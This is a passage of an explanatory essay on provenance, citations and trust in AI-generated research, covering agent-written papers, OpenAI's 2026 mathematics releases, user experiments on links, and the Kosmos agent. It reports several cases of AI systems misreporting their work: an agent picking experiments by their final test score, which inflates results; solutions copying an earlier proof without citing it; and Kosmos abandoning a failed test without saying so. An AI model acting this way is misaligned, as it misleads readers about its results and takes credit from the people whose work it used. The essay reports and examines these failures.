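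Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last, so bias toward its own company's papers doesn't easily explain why the OpenAI judge put OpenAI's agents first. The Anthropic judge was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, but with so few papers the difference could be chance. No human experts have settled the disagreements, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate, and the number 21 is less well supported than the ranking of the companies.

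### Why the checker needs the files

All of these checks depend on the agent's working files, which journals seldom receive. Luo and colleagues measured how much the files help by having a language model judge whether a project contained a methodological flaw. The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites newer figures of 53.7% and 81.5% from Luo and colleagues' work.

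Checking can be difficult even when the files are available. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not finish checking 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because the files exceeded their 10-gigabyte storage limit or took too long to process. Complete logs can also go unchecked. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that experiment-tracking software records runs faithfully but does not force anyone to compare the record with the agent's account.

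Misattribution would be easier to prevent than to detect. If the software inserts each number directly from a named entry in a result file, the model can't copy it from the wrong row, though it could still name the wrong entry. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this would remove most of the errors they saw. Keeping such links seems feasible on a large scale. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes an experiment in which agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, want agents to also record each claim with its evidence and the exact value they read from it.

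A correct link from a number to its run doesn't show why the agent chose that run. Luo and colleagues gave the second version of The AI Scientist sets of five finished experiments, with scores arranged so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best final test result. The agent chose that experiment in 49% of trials. When the final test results were consistent with the earlier ones, it never chose the worst experiment. Picking a winner by its final test score inflates the reported result, because the best score is usually partly luck. The reported number would still match its log entry, and a checker could discover the problem only if the agent had kept records of the other four experiments.

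## Proofs without sources: OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026

Readers can check a mathematical proof from the proof alone, whereas to check a number in an AI agent's paper they need the agent's files. If every step of a proof follows from the ones before it, the theorem is true, whether a professor or a language model wrote it, whatever the writer had read, and however many attempts failed first. This makes mathematics the hardest case in which to argue that machine-generated claims need provenance, and OpenAI produced hundreds of examples in 2026.

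Software strengthens this view, because the reader no longer has to follow the steps. A program called Lean can check a formal proof, and anyone who distrusts OpenAI can run the check on their own computer. The check doesn't use the reference list, so citing or omitting papers doesn't affect whether a step is valid.

Mathematicians can also build on a theorem without knowing how a model found it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, but according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model found arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five papers by outside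 mathematicians that followed from the work.

### What a Lean certificate establishes

A formal proof in Lean consists of a statement and a derivation of it. A small core program checks that each step follows from the axioms or from definitions and theorems it has already checked. An author who can't yet prove a step may write "sorry" in its place, and Lean reports the gap. For ten results that OpenAI released in August, Quartz (2026) reported a 249-page manuscript and Lean files with no "sorry".

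The certificate establishes only the formalized statement, which may differ from the theorem in the manuscript. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that every group of a certain kind has some property, but a mistake in the definition means that no group satisfies it. The formal statement is then true because it has no cases, and Lean will accept a one-line proof. Lean's conventions can also mislead. Subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, and dividing by zero gives 0 instead of an error.

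Checking for such slips takes far less work than checking the proof, because a person only has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. According to noze, a file in the August release lists twelve main results and the axioms each one uses, so a checker can compare twelve statements instead of reading 249 pages. The same file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents had made the comparison so far. Some statements are easy to compare. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a later OpenAI theorem about the Riemann zeta function whose formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. A result that needs many new definitions has more places where an error can occur.

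Some formal proofs also assume published theorems instead of proving them again. References then matter for correctness, because Lean accepts an assumed theorem without proof and someone has to confirm that the cited paper proves it in that form.

Even a complete certificate does not show whether a proof is new. Lean would accept a proof copied from a 1975 paper as readily as an original one.

### Old solutions and borrowed ones

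In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found existing papers that solved them. The site had marked the problems "open" only because Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. His announcement was wrong about whether the problems were unsolved, which a proof checker can't test because it doesn't check the literature.

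First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems its contributors have solved but not published, found that systems borrowed material without citing it. For the first batch, in February 2026, participants ran the systems themselves, so nobody could verify how much people had helped. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI's experts reviewed its model's output and asked it to expand on some answers. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI conceded that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". For the second batch, the organizers ran all four systems and published the logs.

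Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that expert referees graded 39 solutions to ten problems, and that seven problems received at least one solution that was flawless or needed only minor changes. Problem 2 resembled one that its author, Richard Schwartz, had solved in an earlier paper, and three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Several solutions followed that paper's wording line by line and kept its invented terms ("T-patterns", "bends") and its labels for points, but never cited it. The referees would have flagged this as plagiarism if a human had done it. Other solutions cited papers that did not contain the results attributed to them, although some of the systems had tried to check their citations.

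The copied labels make it very unlikely that the systems found the argument independently. The systems had limited access to papers online, so they could have retrieved the earlier paper during the test or reproduced its argument from training data, and the labels don't show which. The solutions could be correct in either case, and a referee who knew the earlier paper had an advantage.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on June 2, 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, warns that models often fail to cite the human work they draw on. It holds human authors responsible both for the correctness of a proof and for complete and accurate citations. Because the tools are bad at attribution, authors have to actively search for the sources behind a result, and they should say in the paper if they can't find them.

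### The misconduct charges of August 2026

OpenAI announced its ten results on August 1. An internal version of a model called Astra had found them, using computation that would cost about $2,000 at the company's normal prices. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then formalized each argument in Lean. According to the first version of the announcement, the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

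In *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Howlett reported objections to two of the ten results. One result shows that some groups are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can't approximate them in a certain way. Its key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, that Andreas Thom co-authored. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge argued that these papers disproved the claim that the problem had seen no progress. He thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best in the manuscript to credit the ideas, and blamed the publicity. Thom called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

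Steven Miller of Yeshiva University went further, telling Howlett that the omissions looked systematic and deliberate and pointed to research misconduct. There is little public evidence of intent. In an earlier note, Miller had offered two other explanations, that OpenAI was careless about citations or that its model couldn't find them, and had hoped for the second.

OpenAI changed the sentence about a decade without progress. In an August 4 version of the announcement, the company took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. It discussed attribution only as a choice between human and machine, arguing that it would be dishonest to claim human authorship of an AI-generated proof. This choice leaves out the earlier mathematicians whose ideas the machine used. Miller had still received no reply by August 16.

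### One missing citation

The missing citation that Miller documents belongs to the first of the ten results, which concerns how densely equal balls can fill space in a very high number of dimensions. The best packing is unknown, so mathematicians look for upper bounds, densities that no packing can exceed. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed how to obtain a bound from a function f that meets three conditions:

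- f is zero or negative at every point at least a distance r from the origin.
- The Fourier transform of f, which describes f as a combination of waves, is never negative.
- f and its Fourier transform have the same positive value at the origin.

The density of any packing is then at most the volume of a ball of radius r/2, so a smaller r gives a better bound.

The hard part is controlling f and its Fourier transform at the same time. The Mellin transform helps with this. If f depends only on the distance x from the origin, its Mellin transform is

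M(s) = ∫ f(x) x^(s−1) dx, for x from 0 to infinity.

In n dimensions, taking the Fourier transform of f replaces s with n − s in M, apart from a known factor. A mathematician can therefore study both f and its Fourier transform through M alone.

OpenAI's manuscript presented applying the Mellin transform to Cohn–Elkies functions as its first new idea, on its second page. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, pointed out that Section 5 of a 2016 paper by Cohn and Miller had already done this. The manuscript did not cite that paper.

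With the citation, readers would have known that the new ideas start after page 2. They could also have compared the formulas with a second account of the technique, written for packings in 8 and 24 dimensions, and found two people who had worked with the technique for a decade. Howlett writes that OpenAI's proof "hinges on" the borrowed argument. Miller doesn't go that far in the note, and praises the result itself. The theorem is true regardless of the citation, and it has a Lean certificate.

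Miller is certain that the 2016 paper was in the training data and sees no other explanation for the similarity. But someone who knows how the Mellin transform behaves might well think of using it here, so the model could have arrived at the step independently. A citation was due either way, and the paper was easy to find, since it was the first result when Miller searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform". An hour later, OpenAI's posting, which does not cite the paper, ranked first.

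Miller stopped after the second page and predicted that other researchers would find similar omissions in the rest of the manuscript. One documented case and the sofic groups dispute make the prediction plausible, but they don't show how common the problem is.

### The release of October 6

OpenAI's next major result led to a dispute that a literature search could not settle. On September 8, it announced that a newer internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI had started the effort a week earlier, after hearing rumors that others had solved famous problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related questions. Buckmaster asked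 whether OpenAI had followed their research direction and whether their private work in Codex, an OpenAI tool, had played a part.

OpenAI denied looking at their data, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches appeared different. But the company said it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. OpenAI therefore apparently can't fully answer Buckmaster's question, which can't be answered from the proof itself.

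On September 21, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI announced that the same model had resolved more than 100 open problems and that a group of mathematicians would advise on releasing the results. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, wrote that the group's nine members were unpaid and independent of OpenAI. The group surveyed mathematicians, received over 600 replies and published its recommendations a week later in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026).

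On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It described the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and Leech and colleagues examined it four days later.

| What the advisory group recommended for proofs that no human yet understands | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite earlier ideas, even if the model rediscovered them | Set up a protocol for citations and promised better ones in future releases |
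| Deposit results in a repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Published both for ten results |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state the status of the rest | Supplied complete Lean certificates for 42% of the problems |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Reported about 4,000 attempted problems |

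OpenAI reported that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. About 156 problems (42%) had complete certificates, leaving about 216 without one. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI planned to add more formalizations, so the certified share has probably risen since.

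The repository's introduction warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. By October 10, fourteen other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

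OpenAI could withdraw all three together because it knew that two depended on the first. Other papers in the release also depend on one another. The proof on Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the release. Someone who finds an error in either result needs to know that the proof relies on it. If a manuscript uses a result without naming it, an error in that result can remain in the manuscript after the result is withdrawn.

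### Ideas from a paper nobody read

Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, give the example of a scholar who, in good faith, asks ChatGPT to develop a half-formed argument. The answer closely follows an obscure paper, Smith (1975), that the scholar has never read. ChatGPT doesn't mention Smith, and the scholar publishes the argument without citing her.

The scholar did not intend to deceive anyone. In ordinary unintentional plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, people forget where they read something, but this scholar never knew the source. Earp and colleagues argue that Smith has still lost credit for her idea if her paper helped produce the text. Disclosing the use of ChatGPT, even with every prompt attached, would stop the scholar from taking undeserved credit but would not credit Smith. A human colleague who passed on Smith's idea without remembering the source might bear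 some of the blame. Earp and colleagues do not think a language model can, so no one bears that share of it.

They admit that the wrong is hard to prove in a particular case. A text as common as the Bible almost certainly influences output that resembles it, but a single obscure paper has only a weak effect on a model's training, and the model might have produced the same idea even if Smith had never written. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) notes that current models also keep no record linking a passage to the documents behind it. The removal tests described earlier cover only documents supplied with the question.

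Miller's case fits this description only in part. OpenAI's staff may never have seen the 2016 paper, but a four-word search would have found it, so the case is closer to ordinary carelessness than to Earp and colleagues' example. The solutions to Schwartz's problem are a clearer case of copying, but no human claimed to have written them.

4gravitons' *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025), a physics blog post, disputes that citations ever recorded where ideas came from. Scholars must cite whoever published an idea first, even when the scholars found it independently. They may thank the people who influenced them in the acknowledgments, which nobody counts. Physicists speak of Yang–Mills theory because Yang and Mills published it, although Wolfgang Pauli seems to have had the idea earlier and Yang may have known this from a letter.

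If this is right, the practical problem becomes much easier. An author has to cite Smith because she came first, and can find her work by searching the literature without knowing what happened inside the model. AGMAI's recommendation follows the same principle. The Erdős episode of 2025 suggests that models could do much of the searching, since GPT-5 found solutions that the person maintaining the list of problems had missed. But a search can't find unpublished work, so it would not help with Buckmaster's question.

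### Credit or scrutiny

*Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three functions of citation: letting readers verify a claim, giving credit, and tracing where information came from. If a program can verify a theorem, readers may not need citations to check it, but they still need them to trace where the information came from. Missing citations in mathematics may therefore matter to more than the people left uncredited.

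In an extension of Earp and colleagues' example, García (1978) finds a subtle error in Smith's paper, and Müller (1981) revises the idea to avoid it. A reader who learns that the argument is Smith's can find García's and Müller's papers. Without that attribution, someone has to rediscover the error and the repair, or researchers go on repeating the mistake.

How much this matters depends on how the reader can check the claim. For a theorem with a complete Lean certificate, García's objection can't invalidate the result. If Smith's error had been in the formal proof, Lean would have rejected the step. The reader still loses an explanation of the idea and a way to judge what is new, which both matter to a mathematician who wants to use the method elsewhere. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favorite technique, and two papers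 that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Others in the field can now look for further uses. If the solutions had omitted the connection, Sauer might have recognized the technique anyway, but most readers would not have.

A missing source also makes errors in an unformalized proof harder to find. A referee who knows that a solution adapts Schwartz's earlier proof can compare the two and concentrate on the places where the new setting differs. Without the citation, the referee must examine every step as if it were new. Abouzaid and colleagues' referees found that AI solutions tended to spell out routine steps and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments". A precise reference there would show whether the standard argument exists.

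The provenance problem is therefore also a matter of scrutiny, except where a program has already checked the proof. Even then, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends that authors understand a paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims rather than rely on software alone. It also recommends citing the source that will help the reader most and giving less weight to who proved a result first, which suggests that citations do more than distribute credit.

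### Why experiments need more than a checker

Lean can check a proof without any record of where it came from, because the proof contains all the evidence for the theorem. The evidence for a claim like "the drug cut relapses by 30%" lies outside the sentence. If someone formalized the trial's statistics, Lean could confirm that the relapse rate fell by 30%, but only with the outcomes of the 400 patients as an assumption. It couldn't detect that a nurse had recorded those outcomes wrongly, that they came from a different trial, or that the patients never existed.

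Misattributed numbers in AI agents' papers show the same weakness, since the arithmetic can be correct even when a number comes from the wrong experiment. Rerunning the code can catch some of these errors if the code and data are available and the computation gives the same result every time. Rerunning code is the closest experimental work comes to proof checking, but it doesn't show where the data came from.

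A proof is equally valid whether it was found on the first attempt or the thousandth, but the number of failed attempts matters when judging an experimental result. If a researcher tests a worthless drug on 20 different outcomes, and each test is independent with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one positive result is 64%. A paper that reports only that result may say nothing false, but readers need a record of the other 19 tests to judge it.

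OpenAI's October release contains both mathematical and empirical claims. Readers can check a theorem with a complete certificate without a record of how the model found it. But the claim that the model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems is empirical, and OpenAI had not released the model. Mathematicians can confirm the 372 solutions by studying the proofs, but to confirm the total they would need the full list of problems, an account of how OpenAI chose them, and records of the roughly 3,600 failures.

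## Do readers follow the links? Experiments on citations and trust

The checks described so far depend on someone wanting to check, but most people who read a machine-written answer just want the answer. They can open a link and compare the source with the sentence that cites it, or they can leave the link closed and take its presence as a sign that the answer is reliable. Readers who rely on that sign will find a bad link as reassuring as a good one.

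Experiments since 2024 suggest that people mostly treat links as a sign that an answer is trustworthy. The effects on trust are small, though, and in one experiment sources helped people reject wrong answers.

### Citations chosen at random

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which had zero, one or five citations each, shown as numbers that revealed a web address on hover. For some participants, the addresses came from a Google search for the text of the answer, so they were relevant, but GPT-4 had not used them to write it. For others, the software picked addresses at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

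Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and looking at a link's address counted as checking even if they never visited the page. People with five citations were more likely to check at least once (59 of 101, against 24 of 96 with one), though five citation numbers are also easier to hover over by accident.

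Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random. In their regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the increase was 0.27 points smaller if they were random. Trust was therefore 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, a difference so small that it could be due to chance.

The gap between random and relevant citations is also odd, because the numerals looked the same until someone moved the mouse over them. If people checked about a tenth of the answers, those would have to score almost three points less to lower the average by 0.27, but checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. Part of the gap probably comes from who happened to be in each group. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so all these differences look more certain than they are.

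People had less trust in the answers they checked than in those they didn't. Ding and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so people check what they already doubt. That is plausible, but the researchers did not assign anyone to check, and seeing an unconvincing web address could also have caused the doubt. They had expected people who found an irrelevant web address to trust the chatbot less on later questions, but saw no such drop.

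### Bad links in AI search results

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable links, and another group of 814 saw the same text without them. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score.

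Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. Both effects are less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but they remained statistically significant (p = 0.03 and 0.04) in a test that randomly reshuffled people between the groups.

The effect on trust was significant for three of the nine questions. One was about government policy to fight inflation, and Google's answer was partly wrong. It included higher government spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". People trusted this answer more when it came with links, although opening that link would have exposed the mistake.

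To see whether people noticed bad links, Li and Aral replaced one link in some of the other answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and participants spent about as long on these pages and clicked about as often. People spent the most time on their first answer, but even there a bad link did not lower trust. Li and Aral report no evidence that participants noticed the bad links, based on ratings, time and clicks. They did not ask participants directly.

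The other links in the answer still worked, so someone who opened one of those would have found nothing wrong. The result is also less precise for irrelevant links, which Li and Aral used for two questions, than for broken links, which they used for five. The margin of error for irrelevant links is wide enough that they could have canceled the whole gain in trust. And a broken link doesn't make an answer false, so people who kept trusting the answer were not necessarily misled.

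Participants with links spent about six seconds longer and made 0.33 more clicks per answer. The count includes clicks on the rating scales, so it doesn't measure how many sources people opened, but such a small increase suggests that they didn't open most links.

### Sources nobody could open

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) tested source icons that participants could not click, so the icons could work only as a signal. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either correct or incorrect, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The space below the answer held source icons, a confidence label or percentage, a combination of these, or nothing.

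The icons produced slightly more trust than a confidence percentage did (an effect size of d = 0.16, where 0.2 is usually called small), and no indicator clearly changed how accurate people thought the answer was. Participants rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones (3.63 versus 3.78 out of 5), even though the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the indicators no longer affected trust.

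Warren and colleagues asked about checking in a survey of 1,000 AI users and in eight interviews, though they did not measure it in this experiment. In the survey, 947 people said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said never, and 14 said always. This is compatible with Ding and colleagues' 9.8%, since "some of the time" can mean one answer in ten, but people may also overstate how often they check. One interviewee admitted to skipping sources when in a rush. Another, describing an answer with a link, said "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

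### Less trust, the same edits

Researchers should have better reasons to check than survey participants do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, most of whom used language models every week. Each had to improve two drafts of about 300 words written by Google's Gemini. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against critical reviewers. Participants could ask a chatbot questions about the papers while they worked.

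Participants used a different display for each draft. In the ordinary version, clicking on a sentence in the chatbot's answer brought up the source passage. PaperTrail split both the answers and the papers into claims and matched them. It showed which of the papers' relevant claims the answer had included, listed the omitted ones on red cards, and flagged evidence that seemed unsupported by the papers. The experiment therefore compared two forms of link and did not test a display without sources.

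Trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary display and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.44). To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted how many words participants had added, deleted or replaced, leaving out common words such as "the":

reliance = 1 − (number of word changes / number of words in the longer version)

A participant who replaced 50 words of a 200-word draft would score 0.75, and one who changed nothing would score 1. The averages were 0.73 with the ordinary display and 0.75 with PaperTrail, so participants kept about as much of the model's text with PaperTrail even though they trusted the model less.

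More than half of the participants blamed lack of time. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per draft, and the chatbot took around 90 seconds to answer a question not on a prepared list. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the display cluttered on a laptop. Participants rated PaperTrail significantly lower on usability.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer further explanations. Learning the new display may have taken effort away from editing. Some participants may have left the text alone because they expected PaperTrail to alert them to problems. Participants may also have split into two groups that reacted in opposite ways, which the average would hide. The researchers also argue that people under pressure rely on quick judgments, and that they rarely find out whether their corrections improved a text, so they don't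 learn when to act on their doubts.

The measure of reliance has a serious weakness because it ignores what people changed. If a 200-word draft gave the wrong crew size and a participant corrected only that number, the score would be 0.995, close to complete reliance, even though the participant had found and fixed the error. Nobody assessed the quality of the edited texts. With only 26 people and widely varying scores, the experiment could also have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. The experiment shows that lower trust did not lead to heavy rewriting, but not whether people missed errors they should have caught.

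### When sources helped

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that links can help readers check answers. They first watched 16 people think aloud while answering factual questions with ChatGPT. The participants looked for sources to verify details, and were less likely to accept a wrong answer when the sources contained helpful information.

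In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions that had a definite right answer. For each question, they saw a response attributed to a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared these responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. Every participant saw several of these combinations.

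Explanations made people more likely to adopt Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them less likely to adopt wrong answers and more likely to adopt right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. A checking tool should have this effect, whereas a mere signal would have raised reliance on right and wrong answers alike. In Warren and colleagues' summary, people who verified sources judged better when to rely on the model, but some still accepted wrong answers.

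The signal also affected participants in this experiment. When Theta gave sources, an explanation or both, participants were more confident in their own answers, thought Theta had justified its answer better, and were less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What participants had to do | Access to the source | Were some answers deliberately wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
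| Ding and colleagues | Rate answers to their own questions | Web address on moving the mouse | No |
| Li and Aral | Rate answers to set questions | Clickable links | No |
| Warren and colleagues | Rate one answer | None | Yes |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Edit a draft | Passages or matched claims beside the answer | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer factual questions | Clickable links | Yes |

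The difference in tasks probably explains most of the contrast between Kim and colleagues' results and Li and Aral's. Both studies used ordinary clickable links, so the form of the link can't explain it. Kim and colleagues' participants had to commit to an answer that could be wrong, which gave them a reason to check the sources. Li and Aral's participants only rated answers, so they lost nothing by rating one too highly. They received a fixed $2.40 and typically finished all nine answers in about 11 minutes, so opening a source meant spending more time for no extra pay.

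The experiments also measured different things. An experiment without deliberately wrong answers can't show that a rise in trust is a mistake. Trusting answers with links slightly more is reasonable if they are usually more accurate than those without. Ding and colleagues' participants may well have been right to trust most of what GPT-4 told them. The inflation answer is better evidence of false assurance, because the links raised trust in a text that contained an error, but it is a single question.

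Time matters even when people have a motive to check. The NASA researchers had a demanding task and the sources at hand, but only about 20 minutes for four papers of 11 to 16 pages each.

The effect of expertise is less clear. In Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust more among people without a college degree, which suggests that education makes readers somewhat less susceptible to them. The NASA participants were highly educated, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues had excluded anyone who knew the four papers well. None of these experiments tested specialists reading about their own narrow subject, who might recognize a wrong citation without opening it.

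How a system presents evidence affects how often people check it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), non-experts judged whether claims were true with the help of an AI system, and could easily inspect the underlying evidence. They used the evidence consistently, regardless of how certain the system was or whether its advice was right. They looked at it less often when the system also explained its verdict in ordinary prose, but returned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate. This is a problem for research reports, which are almost entirely fluent explanation. Participants also tried to guess how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had removed the sources' names.

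The interviewees in *When Should I Trust This?* wanted the answer to include excerpts from the source, because excerpts take less effort to check than a link to a whole page. That fits the timing experiments described earlier, in which shorter passages saved time. But both displays in the PaperTrail experiment offered something similar, so convenient evidence doesn't guarantee that people will correct a text. No experiment has varied task, time, expertise and form separately, so we can only guess at their relative importance.

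### Checking on behalf of others

These experiments can't show how peer reviewers behave. Reviewers are expected to find faults, and they have a reputation to protect, at least with the editor. They also usually have hours to read a paper, not just a minute to read an answer, so they should be more likely to open links than Li and Aral's participants were. Yet reviewers at a leading AI conference missed dozens of invented references, so being a reviewer doesn't ensure that someone checks the sources. An experiment could give reviewers manuscripts with planted citation errors and record which sources they open, but none of these studies did so.

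Average trust ratings also don't measure how a link can benefit people who never open it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each reader has a 1% chance of opening a particular bad link, noticing the problem and reporting it. If a paper has 500 readers who act independently, the chance that at least one will report the error is 99%. With five readers the chance is 5%, and a chatbot's answer usually has only one reader. Catching a bad link therefore depends much more on the individual reader in a private answer than in a published paper.

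Even for a widely read paper, reporting an error helps other readers only if someone acts on the report. Readers may also all check the same few suspicious sentences and skip the plausible ones, in which case 500 readers would catch far fewer errors than the calculation suggests.

Auditors can check citations more systematically on readers' behalf. The studies of deep research agents could compare thousands of citations with their sources only because the agents had supplied them. When developers use such results to fix a system, they also help readers who never click a link. Low click rates are therefore a poor reason to leave links out, but a developer or journal that relies on links for catching errors has to arrange for someone to open them.

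## Systems that attach a source to every statement: Kosmos and verbatim quotation

Some developers build systems that must attach a source to each statement as they write it. Readers can then open a source for every statement, though they may not, and software can check part of each link in advance. The most ambitious early example is Kosmos, an AI research agent that the start-up Edison Scientific released in November 2025.

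### How Kosmos keeps track of its sources

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research question, and the system works in cycles for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In each cycle it starts up to ten numbered tasks, in which one kind of agent searches the literature and another writes and runs code. Summaries of the results go into a shared store called a world model, which Kosmos uses to choose its next tasks. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

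Kosmos finishes by writing three or four reports, in which each statement cites either a publication or a Jupyter notebook, a file that holds code together with its output. In the company's announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) promise more precise links, to the specific lines of code or passages behind each conclusion.

### Following one statement back

One Kosmos report concluded that higher blood levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. The estimate behind this conclusion is in the notebook for task r11. Kosmos used Mendelian randomization, a method that treats inherited genetic variants somewhat like random assignment to a treatment. It found an effect of −0.231 on an MRI measure that rises with scarring, so more SOD2 went with less scarring. Scientists who ran their own analysis got −0.258.

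The notebook is clearer about SOD2's role than the Kosmos paper by Mitchener and colleagues, where a heading calls SOD2 "a driver of myocardial fibrosis". That wording suggests that the protein causes scarring.

Task r12 was supposed to test whether the same genetic variant affects both SOD2 and the heart. The test failed because columns had clashing names and because some p-values were stored as zero, which led Kosmos to misidentify thousands of variants. Kosmos then switched to another method instead of repairing the code, and got a nearly certain positive result. The scientists' analysis agreed, so the switch probably did no harm. Someone who read only the conclusion would not know that the first attempt had failed.

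In task r41, Kosmos proposed that a genetic variant disrupts the site where miR-222, a small RNA molecule, attaches to the SOD2 gene's messenger RNA. A published study shows that miR-222 attaches somewhere in this region, but not exactly where, and databases predict no attachment site at the variant's position. The notebook and the study both exist, but neither establishes that the variant disrupts attachment.

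### How scientists rated the statements

Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to mark each of 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. The group sizes below are calculated from the percentages they published.

| Type of statement | How the scientists checked it | Statements | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Ran their own analysis of the dataset | 55 | 85.5% |
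| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | Judged whether it followed from results they had to assume were correct | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | | 102 | 79.4% |

The scientists were instructed not to open the links, so their ratings show how often the statements were true, not how often the sources supported them. A true statement that cited the wrong paper would have counted as accurate.

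The procedure was also somewhat lenient. When a scientist was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again, which an ordinary reader can't do. A literature statement could pass even if the evidence for parts of it was inconclusive. The result for interpretations is based on 19 statements, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

A typical report presents three or four findings with about 25 claims each. At 79.4% accuracy, 15 to 21 of those 75 to 100 claims would be wrong, and the links don't show which. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably identify the wrong ones.

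### What a reader can find behind the links

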